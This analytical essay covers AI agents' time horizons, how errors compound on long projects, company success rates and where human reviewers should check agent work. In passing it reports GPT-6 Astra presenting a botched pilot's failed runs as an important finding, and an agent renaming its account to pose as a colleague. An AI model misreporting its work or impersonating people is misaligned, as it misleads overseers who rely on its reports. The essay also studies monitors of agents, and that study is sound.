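Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. On these assumptions, agents would start completing 12-hour tasks 99% of the time in about December 2027 if $k$ is 1, or about March 2029 if $k$ is 0.6. If the doubling time went back to seven months, they would reach that success rate 43 months after February 2026 if $k$ is 1, or 71 months after if $k$ is 0.6.

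Some evidence suggests that $k$ stays fixed. METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. The 50% and 80% horizons have also followed very similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. But this evidence covers only the part of the curve that METR can measure, which does not include the 99% horizon.

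If $k$ does fall, the delay gets longer. If it dropped from 0.6 to 0.5 while the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take 44 months instead of 37 to reach today's 50% horizon. The approach that lengthens the 50% horizon fastest may therefore take longer to produce dependable work.

### What would happen on a 2,000-hour project?

Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours works alone on a 2,000-hour project, which is about a year of full-time work for one person, and someone grades the result only at the end. The project is 50 times as long as the horizon, so the Weibull curve gives a success probability of $2^{-50^k}$. With $k=1$ this is $2^{-50}$, or about one in a million billion. With $k=0.6$ it is 0.07%, and with the human $k$ of 0.37 it is 5%. METR's logistic curve gives 3%.

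These curves imply the same date for an agent reaching a 50% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, but they differ in how gradually the success rate rises. The horizon has to double 5.6 times to go from 40 hours to 2,000, which takes about 20 months at the current rate whatever $k$ is.

| Months from now | $k=1$ | $k=0.6$ | $k=0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 10% | 24% |
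| 20 | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| 30 | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| 40 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

If $k$ is 1, agents will almost always fail at year-long projects until shortly before they can do them, and will be dependable soon after. If $k$ is 0.37, they will succeed occasionally long before that point, and there will still be failures long after it. Agents with the same horizon and the same rate of progress could therefore complete none of these projects today or one in 20, depending on $k$. Someone who sees no successes could conclude that such projects are many years away, while someone who sees one in 20 could conclude that they are nearly solved.

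We can't determine from existing data which curve is right at this length. In March 2026, METR's collection had no task longer than 30 hours. The November update added longer ones, as Newsroom America reported, but timing four people on a single year-long task of 2,000 hours would take four years of paid work. A researcher would need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true success rate were 5%, and about 4,200 if it were 0.07%.

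Tasks of 160 hours, or about a month of human work, would be a more realistic test. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about three out of 50 such tasks if $k$ is 1, ten if it is 0.6, and 16 if it is 0.37. These differences would help show which curve fits best at four times the horizon, but wouldn't prove that the best-fitting curve still holds at 50 times.

As with METR's shorter tasks, even a correct average could come from a mixture of easy and hard projects. If a 5% success rate means a 5% chance on every project, anyone who can afford 20 attempts at a project will get one success on average. If it means the agent can do only one project in 20, repeating the attempt will usually waste money.

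### How forecasters have handled compounding

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly a forecast based on the trend can go out of date. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend alone pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case growth was speeding up. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

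No measurement had passed 24 hours at that point. Cotra abandoned the forecast because so much of the growth it predicted had happened in the first two months, and because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The two forecasts differ mostly in their doubling times. Ten months of growth from 12 hours gives 32 hours at seven months per doubling, 60 hours at 4.3 months and 82 hours at 3.6 months.

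Cotra also questions whether horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks of work. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several workers because each action depends on the one before. A project that takes many people several months may be more like a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were completely true, agents that could "consistently" do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

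By the product rule, an agent's chance of completing a long project by dividing it into shorter tasks depends heavily on how "consistently" it completes each one. A 2,000-hour project contains 25 tasks of 80 hours. If nobody checks the results, a 90% success rate on each task gives the project a 7% chance of success, and a 50% chance requires a 97.3% success rate on each task. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds on 97.3% of 80-hour tasks already has a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, so dividing the project does not by itself improve the agent's chances.

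But with a perfect check after each 80-hour task, an agent that succeeds only half the time would still finish the project in about 4,000 hours of work. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for projects whose parts can be tested separately, and weak when the parts can only be judged together.

A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. That calendar time is close to the length of the critical path, including delays at merge points. It would measure how much of a project has to happen in sequence, but it isn't the right task length for the half-life model, which counts all the work on parallel branches.

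Other forecasters don't model subtask failures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasting methods extrapolate research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate), the extra productivity that staff report, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A fuller model, adjusted to match the latest estimate of how much AI speeds up research, gives a median of February 2027.

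METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI might account for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

If AI helps researchers cut errors sooner, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time, and the next agents help more. This feedback could make horizons grow faster than exponentially. Progress at twice the historical rate would shorten the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, which is close to METR's latest figure. Much of the speed-up probably has some other cause, though, because METR had already found a doubling time of about three months for models released since 2024.

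Leaving compounding out of a forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. If staff report that AI makes them more productive, the gain they report is what remains after time lost to failed runs and rework, so the trend in productivity reflects how errors have compounded so far. But people in these companies still choose the work, notice mistakes and restart failed runs, and the forecast is about the point at which they stop. A trend measured with people involved will overstate what AI can do without them if their checking catches errors that AI reviewers would miss, but not if AI reviewers would catch the same errors.

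Forecasts from METR's trend also depend on their starting point. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on such work grew as fast as METR's, they would take 18 or 19 months to reach the current extrapolated lengths.

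## How well do benchmark horizons carry over to real projects?

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that an agent can finish alone on a computer, with a fixed goal and automatic scoring. As Naam points out, the need for automatic scoring favors clear-cut tasks over the messier work people do in their jobs. Real projects are more likely to have hidden dependencies, unclear goals, long waits for people or systems, and errors that nobody finds until late. The network model predicts a different effect for each of these problems.

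### What should the messier parts of a project do?

Hidden dependencies between subtasks can make a job more likely to fail, and planning around them can make it take longer. The shop's six modules form 15 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 2% chance of being incompatible, as in the earlier mix-up between pounds and pence. The chance that all 15 pairs are compatible is then 74%, which lowers the chance that the whole job is right from 28% to 21%. If the planner anticipates the problem and has one agent write the modules in sequence, the job takes 12 hours on average instead of 8.45.

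An unclear goal affects every subtask at once. A 10% chance that the agent misunderstands what the shop wants lowers the job's chance of success only from 28% to 25%, but the same risk limits success to 90% on even the shortest task. Neither retrying nor tests that the agent wrote for the wrong goal will help. The agent may well finish on time, so the delay comes after delivery, when the owner asks for something else.

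Waiting has little effect on correctness, but each hour of waiting on the critical path delays the finish by an hour. The agent that orders parts in the earlier example waits more than three weeks for approval and delivery, so doing its own steps ten times faster would hardly change the finish date.

Errors found late take longer to fix because other work already depends on them. If the shop spots a flaw in the database design immediately, redoing the design takes an hour on average. If the flaw only shows up in the joint test, the agent may have to redo the design, the database, the copying tool and all six modules, then repeat the test, which takes an average of 6.45 hours if durations are exponentially distributed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case from October 2026. The day after OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from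 an internal model, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### What OpenAI and Google measured in their own work

OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, using a method described in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

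OpenAI's method differs from METR's in ways that could raise or lower the results. METR times people on many of its tasks, while OpenAI's human times are estimates. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they probably don't delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also distort the success rate considerably. If 30% of tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

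According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that take humans two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so better delegation may explain some of the improvement.

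The mix of tasks can matter a lot because success varies so much by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing the share of checks from 30% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 41% to 57% with no change in the agents.

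Counting only unaided successes also makes the rates lower than a researcher might expect from daily experience. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that more than 70% of these tasks succeeded when people could step in. OpenAI also said that month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the lower unaided rates, because the intern works under human direction.

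For Google, Naam took an internal horizon from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026. Naam reports that a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's horizon at 80% success and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It adds that AI is automating some parts of the work but that humans remain involved.

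### Naam's critique and the replies to it

Naam estimates benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR horizons. The research group Epoch AI produces the index by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The 26.7-hour figure is for the best models as of 1 September. The smaller ratios given earlier, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, come from matching the models instead. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very fast progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in real work.

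The larger ratios depend on lengths that METR has had great trouble measuring. With METR's logistic curve and a $\beta$ of 0.86, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 134 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could support in May. The matched comparison is fairer, though it also involves some extrapolation. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the matched one implies that the models used at OpenAI have a benchmark 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours and a 50% horizon of about 33 hours.

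One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert. This objection has some merit, because a model can be stronger in one field than in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model an overall score of 166, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Using the overall score would therefore overstate its horizon on software tasks. But this two-point gap is only half the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162, so it can explain only a small part of a factor of 33.

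Even if Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, that can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than on benchmarks, though it might mean longer horizons on real work at Anthropic. The public evidence about Anthropic is also hard to compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

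The remaining objection, that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, is stronger. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. If 19% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs a 99% success rate on the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon on all tasks is its 99% horizon on the possible ones. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

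### How much of the gap does compounding explain?

We can test these explanations against the October success rates, assuming typical task lengths of three hours and six hours for the two groups. The table compares OpenAI's results with four calculations. The constant hazard rate gives 80% success at 12 minutes, and the benchmark curve is METR's logistic with a 50% horizon of 33 hours.

| Task length | OpenAI's agents | Constant hazard rate | Benchmark curve | Benchmark curve, 19% of tasks impossible | Benchmark curve, human times a tenth as long, 10% impossible |
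|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 80% | 99% | 80% | 83% |
| 3 hours | 46% | 3.5% | 89% | 72% | 47% |
| 6 hours | 35% | 0.1% | 81% | 66% | 34% |

Agents that fail one in five 12-minute tasks still finish about a third of six-hour ones. If their failure rate per minute were constant, they would almost never finish a six-hour task. A Weibull curve has a shape parameter $k$ of 0.46 when fitted through the 12-minute and three-hour figures, and 0.44 through the three-hour and six-hour figures. Both are below the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for the strongest models on METR's tasks. As with METR's data, a low $k$ probably means that easy and hard tasks are mixed together, so OpenAI's researchers presumably delegate a more varied mix of tasks than METR's.

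Much of the shortfall is already present in 12-minute tasks, where the benchmark curve predicts 99% success. Errors have little time to accumulate in such short tasks, so agents probably fail them for reasons that exist from the start, such as a vague request, missing background or an impossible goal. Impossible tasks alone don't explain the shortfall, because if they were the only cause, success at three and six hours would be much higher than it is.

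The last column also accounts for a difference in how the two scales measure human time. METR's horizons are closer to the times of outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code. If so, a task that counts as three hours at OpenAI might count as 30 hours on METR's scale. If human times differ tenfold and 10% of tasks are impossible, the resulting success rates are within three percentage points of all three of OpenAI's figures.

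That fit is only a demonstration, since it adjusts two numbers to match three figures, and METR's comparison covered only a few repairs to one organization's software. The fit does show that a 33-fold gap could arise even if agents were no worse at real work of the same difficulty. Most of the gap at 80% success probably comes from task mix, human times and scoring. Compounding can explain part of the further fall from 80% to 35%, but we can't separate its effect from differences in difficulty using these figures.

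Whatever the reason for the difference, the company figures may still be the better guide for planning. If a task takes an experienced colleague three hours, a manager should expect an agent's chance of finishing it to be closer to 46% than 89%.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that it is, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon would have slightly more than doubled in those four months.

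OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks, by contrast, imply that the horizon grew at close to METR's rate on benchmarks. With a $k$ of 0.45, going from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks requires the horizon to become about four times as long, and going from 13% to 35% on still longer tasks requires slightly more. Over the seven months from March, that is a doubling about every 3.4 months.

Both could be right if most of the growth came before June, or if researchers began delegating vaguer and riskier tasks. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could do. On the curve in the last column of the table, raising the share of such tasks from 10% to 15% would cut the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only 14%. A company could therefore see little growth in its 80% horizon while its agents improved quickly. Tracking one fixed set of internal tasks over time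 would show which explanation is correct.

### Work that needs judgment

Agents have a harder time without quick feedback on whether their approach is working. A failing test prompts a programmer or an agent to try again, but a poor choice of research question may look fine for months. In the network model, such a choice is an early subtask with a silent error, and all the later work depends on that subtask.

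The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The two findings are compatible if a design can be competent but not worth running. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

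Scores on this scale can't be converted into a horizon in hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so we don't know whether agents' judgment is improving as fast as their software work or several times more slowly.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, in five categories that included graphic design and planning research. They marked the results against a rubric of the standards that an employee's work has to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

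The product rule helps explain why 65% can be far from success. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To pass half of these tasks, it would need to meet each requirement 93% of the time. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally difficult, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning the easier points. But the share of finished work that needs no correction could still stay near zero for a long time while the average score rises, then climb quickly.

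One of the failures was the kind of silent error that can spoil a whole project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failed runs as an important finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had finished and produced a report would have missed the error.

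A later round included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of the six models tested. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard. This supports Naam's view that a benchmark index is a poor guide to unaided work.

The test leaves out some successes. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always look difficult. The failures show that the agents couldn't replace an employee on these tasks, but work that meets 65% of the requirements may still save a person time.

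### When people set the finishing time

How much time agents save is a different question from how often they succeed alone, and it is hard to measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe problems with a METR study that compared software developers working with and without AI. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long they had spent on each task.

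METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, used a different design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

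Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had a reason to refuse, but the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people without one. It also used a single task, on which progress is easy to measure because anyone can time the script. The pilot measured active human work, so 1.8 is the saving in people's time, which may differ from the saving in calendar days.

The effect on a whole project depends on what else lies on its critical path. Suppose a share $f$ of the path consists of human steps that stay the same length, and agents do the rest $s$ times as fast. The whole path then becomes faster by a factor of

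$$\frac{1}{f+(1-f)/s}.$$

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

| Human share of the critical path | Agents 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a project has a 40-hour critical path and ten of those hours go to decisions and approvals that only people can make, agents that work ten times as fast shorten the path to 13 hours. Doubling the agents' speed after that saves only another hour and a half, because the ten hours of human work remain. By the same calculation, if half of a project's critical path were work like the METR pilot task and the rest took as long as before, replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 would shorten the project by 22%.

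Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup if you apply it only to the original critical path. Suppose a project has 20 hours of programming and, in parallel, eight hours of legal review. The programming determines when the project finishes, and agents can do all of it, so the law predicts that agents ten times as fast will make the project ten times as fast. But the programming then takes two hours while the lawyers still need eight, so the project takes eight hours and is only 2.5 times as fast.

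When a person has to review every attempt, each failure adds to the human time a task takes. If an agent works for one hour, a person reviews the result for two, and half of the attempts pass, a success takes six hours on average. Doubling the agent's speed cuts that to five hours, while raising its success rate to 90% instead cuts it to three hours and 20 minutes. Once agents are fast, making them more reliable can therefore shorten a project more than making them faster, even if a reviewer is always available.

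OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers already have little time to supervise each agent. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising them would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of an agent's work. In September, OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

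Both experiments and researchers' own work can hold up research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work by roughly four to nine times to double the overall pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from more computing power, so researchers would have to find improvements to algorithms two to three times as fast to double the total. They also need computing power for experiments to test their ideas. In Cotra's model, labor and experiments are about equally important, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the speed of labor. Finding improvements two to three times as fast therefore requires labor to be four to nine times as fast. Because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten times, close to the 12 times that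 Anthropic's staff informally report.

In Cotra's model, discovery speeds up with the square root of researchers' speed, with no upper limit. Making researchers 100 times as fast would speed up discovery tenfold, because they could make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take up half of a project's critical path, the project can never go more than twice as fast unless the experiments get shorter too. Cotra's model is more plausible for a research program that can choose among many experiments, while Amdahl's law is more plausible for a project that has to complete a particular one.

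## Where in a project should people check an agent's work?

People can't review everything a busy agent does, so they have to choose where to check. The shop's job shows how much this choice matters, assuming checks take no time and find every mistake. Each check covers the work since the previous one. If it finds a mistake, the agent redoes that whole block with the same chance of success as before. A block of $n$ one-hour subtasks then takes $n/0.9^n$ hours of work on average. The shop always checks the finished job, and the table shows the effect of adding earlier checks. Finishing times assume exponentially distributed durations.

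| Checks added to the final one | Agent work (hours) | Finishing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 29.9 |
| At the merge point | 31.1 | 21.0 |
| After the opening sequence | 24.7 | 16.4 |
| After the opening sequence and at the merge point | 19.9 | 13.2 |
| After the opening sequence and after each parallel subtask | 15.2 | 11.3 |

A single check after the opening sequence saves more than one at the merge point because it splits the job more evenly. It leaves blocks of four and eight subtasks, while a check at the merge point leaves blocks of ten and two, and the agent gets a block of ten right only 35% of the time.

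Checking the six modules separately saves another 4.6 hours of work. All six are right only 53% of the time, and if the merge check returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent has to redo all six whenever any of them is wrong. If the reviewer at the merge point can tell which modules are wrong, one joint check saves as much work as six separate ones.

### What is a check worth?

Suppose we could add a check between block A, which takes $a$ hours and succeeds with probability $P_A$, and block B, which takes $b$ hours and succeeds with probability $P_B$. Without the check, the agent repeats both blocks until both are right, which takes $(a+b)/(P_AP_B)$ hours on average. With it, the work falls to $a/P_A + b/P_B$. The reviewer has to make the check after every attempt at A, or $1/P_A$ times on average. Dividing the saving by that number shows that the check is worthwhile if it costs less than

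$$\frac{b\,(1-P_A) + a\,(1-P_B)}{P_B}$$

hours of agent work. The first term is for work that the agent would otherwise build on a faulty A. The second is for good work in A that the agent would otherwise redo because B went wrong.

The limit for the check after the shop's opening sequence is 11.7 hours of agent work. With that check in place, the limit for a merge check is only 2.6 hours. At the earlier prices of £6 an hour for the agent and £60 an hour for a reviewer, 2.6 hours of agent work costs about £15, so the merge check pays for itself only if the review takes no more than about 15 minutes.

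The first term is large when A often fails and a lot of work depends on it, so it makes sense to check early subtasks that many others build on. In the earlier example, the shop lost almost five and a half hours by finding a flaw in the database design at the joint test instead of immediately. Since the design is wrong 10% of the time, an immediate check saves about 33 minutes on average. But the check saves nothing if the reviewer can't recognise the flaw yet. Some flaws may only show once a module uses the design, in which case it would be better to have the agent finish and test one module before starting the other five.

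Checking branches before they merge stops one bad module from spoiling the joint work. It won't catch modules that are correct separately but don't fit together, like the two modules where one uses pounds and the other uses pence. Finding that error requires checking the modules together.

The formula counts only wasted work, so it undervalues checks before steps that nobody can undo. A check between the joint test and the switch to the new database saves only 15 minutes of agent work on average, but it is the last chance to stop the shop from going live with faulty software. For such steps, we should compare the cost of a review with the harm it prevents. Suppose 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, a reviewer catches 90% of those, and each review costs £5. Reviewing is then worthwhile if a wrong payment costs more than about £280.

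Two sets of guidelines recommend deciding where people should check an agent's work based on the risk and reversibility of its actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fixed points for human decisions, chosen by these two factors and the action's sensitivity, because nobody can approve every action in a long chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending the rest to people.

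Irreversible actions seem rare enough for people to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface, and a model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. The approvals help only if the system identifies irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

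All this assumes we know which subtasks are likely to fail, but we may not know that on a new kind of project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests placing checkpoints where earlier failures occurred, and where the evidence shows a person can still change the outcome.

### What factories worked out about inspection

Manufacturers have the same problem when a product passes through several stages and any stage can introduce a defect. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) covers both where to inspect and what share of items to inspect there. The total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point of the set of possible plans, so most plans can be ruled out when looking for the cheapest one.

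*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (White, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it. Intuitively, if inspecting one item is worth the cost, so is inspecting the next, because it is just as likely to be defective. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (Britney, 1972) finds the same all-or-nothing pattern in production networks whose stages don't form a single line, if costs have a suitable shape.

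For agents, this means that if a type of subtask has the same risk every time, reviewing a random third of the cases is rarely the most efficient way to prevent errors. A random sample can still help measure the error rate, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating how much automatic checks miss by sampling the work they didn't flag.

The simple pattern depends on inspectors being accurate and available. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) allows for inspectors who make mistakes. The best policy at a stage is then usually still to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but there are exceptions. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* covers the case in which inspection effort is limited.

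Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, applied the theory to a Hewlett-Packard plant whose managers suspected they were testing too much. Boards went through three tests. The later tests found subtler faults, but their causes were harder to identify, so repairs cost more. Similarly, the shop's joint test can reveal that orders are failing without showing which module is causing the failures.

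Even at a plant that made between 1,000 and 10,000 boards of each type a year, Chevalier and Wein couldn't collect all the data their model needed, so the plant used only parts of the model. Their limited figures still suggested a clear improvement over the plant's old policy. A company may give an agent a particular project only once, and would then have to estimate error rates from similar subtasks on other projects.

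### What if mistakes come early or late?

The best place for a check depends on where the mistakes are. In the next table, the shop's overall chance of success is still 28%, but the risk is concentrated in different subtasks. In the "early" column, the agent gets each of the first four subtasks right 80% of the time and each of the others about 95.5% of the time. In the "late" column, it gets each of the last two right 60% of the time and each of the others about 97.6%. The figures are average hours of agent work.

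| Checks added to the final one | Evenly spread | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| At the merge point | 31.1 | 34.5 | 18.3 |
| After the opening sequence | 24.7 | 21.4 | 30.1 |
| Both | 19.9 | 19.9 | 16.9 |

The check after the opening sequence provides most of the benefit if mistakes come early, and the merge check does if they come late. In that case the merge check finds few mistakes, and it helps mainly by confirming that the first ten subtasks are right, so the agent doesn't have to redo them when one of the last two goes wrong.

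The evidence suggests that mistakes come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required research. The error that caused the failure came, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. In the runs where the gap between the error and the visible failure was measurable, the median gap was 67% of the run.

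As with Mittal's results, early first errors don't by themselves show that the error rate is higher at the start. A constant error rate would produce a median of 18% if only about 2% of runs succeeded, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it.

Agents that go wrong may also keep running for a long time, so the mistake appears earlier, as a share of the run, than it would in a run of normal length. In one example from the study, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Whatever the error rate was, a person who checked the agent's work after the first few actions could have prevented most of that wait.

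### What should the reviewer look at?

In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. This suggests that reviewers should compare the agent's claims with what its tools returned, instead of reading only the finished output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people who see only the output can't reliably catch agents' errors.

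The study also estimated which kinds of control could have caught each failure. Several could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Goal, scope and conditions for success fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
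| Human review | 33% |

Human review was never judged the most direct control, but these figures are weak evidence against using people. The runs included no people, and a language model judged what would have helped by reading the records; nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. A person who read the same evidence as the independent judge could presumably catch many of the same errors.

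In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so returning to a saved state would have repeated it. Retrying such a run may not help until someone corrects the fault, so a reviewer who rejects work also needs to say what has to change.

Finding the decisions worth reviewing is difficult. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI monitors that point people to these decisions. In one test, monitors read real coding sessions up to just before the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision that led to the objection. The best of eight models scored 0.52 out of 1. Most models scored higher when each action in the record was grouped with its evidence. For now, a reviewer who looks only at what a monitor flags will probably miss many important decisions.

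### Reviewers who miss errors or raise false alarms

When a check misses errors, the agent does less rework, so the job appears to take less effort than it should. Suppose the shop reviews the work after the opening sequence, at the merge point and at the end, and each review covers only the latest block.

| Reviewer | Agent work (hours) | Chance that the accepted job is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 19.9 | 100% |
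| Misses 1 faulty block in 10 | 18.6 | 85% |
| Misses 3 faulty blocks in 10 | 16.5 | 64% |
| Rejects 2 good blocks in 10 | 24.8 | 100% |
| Misses 1 faulty block in 10 and rejects 2 good blocks in 10 | 22.9 | 82% |

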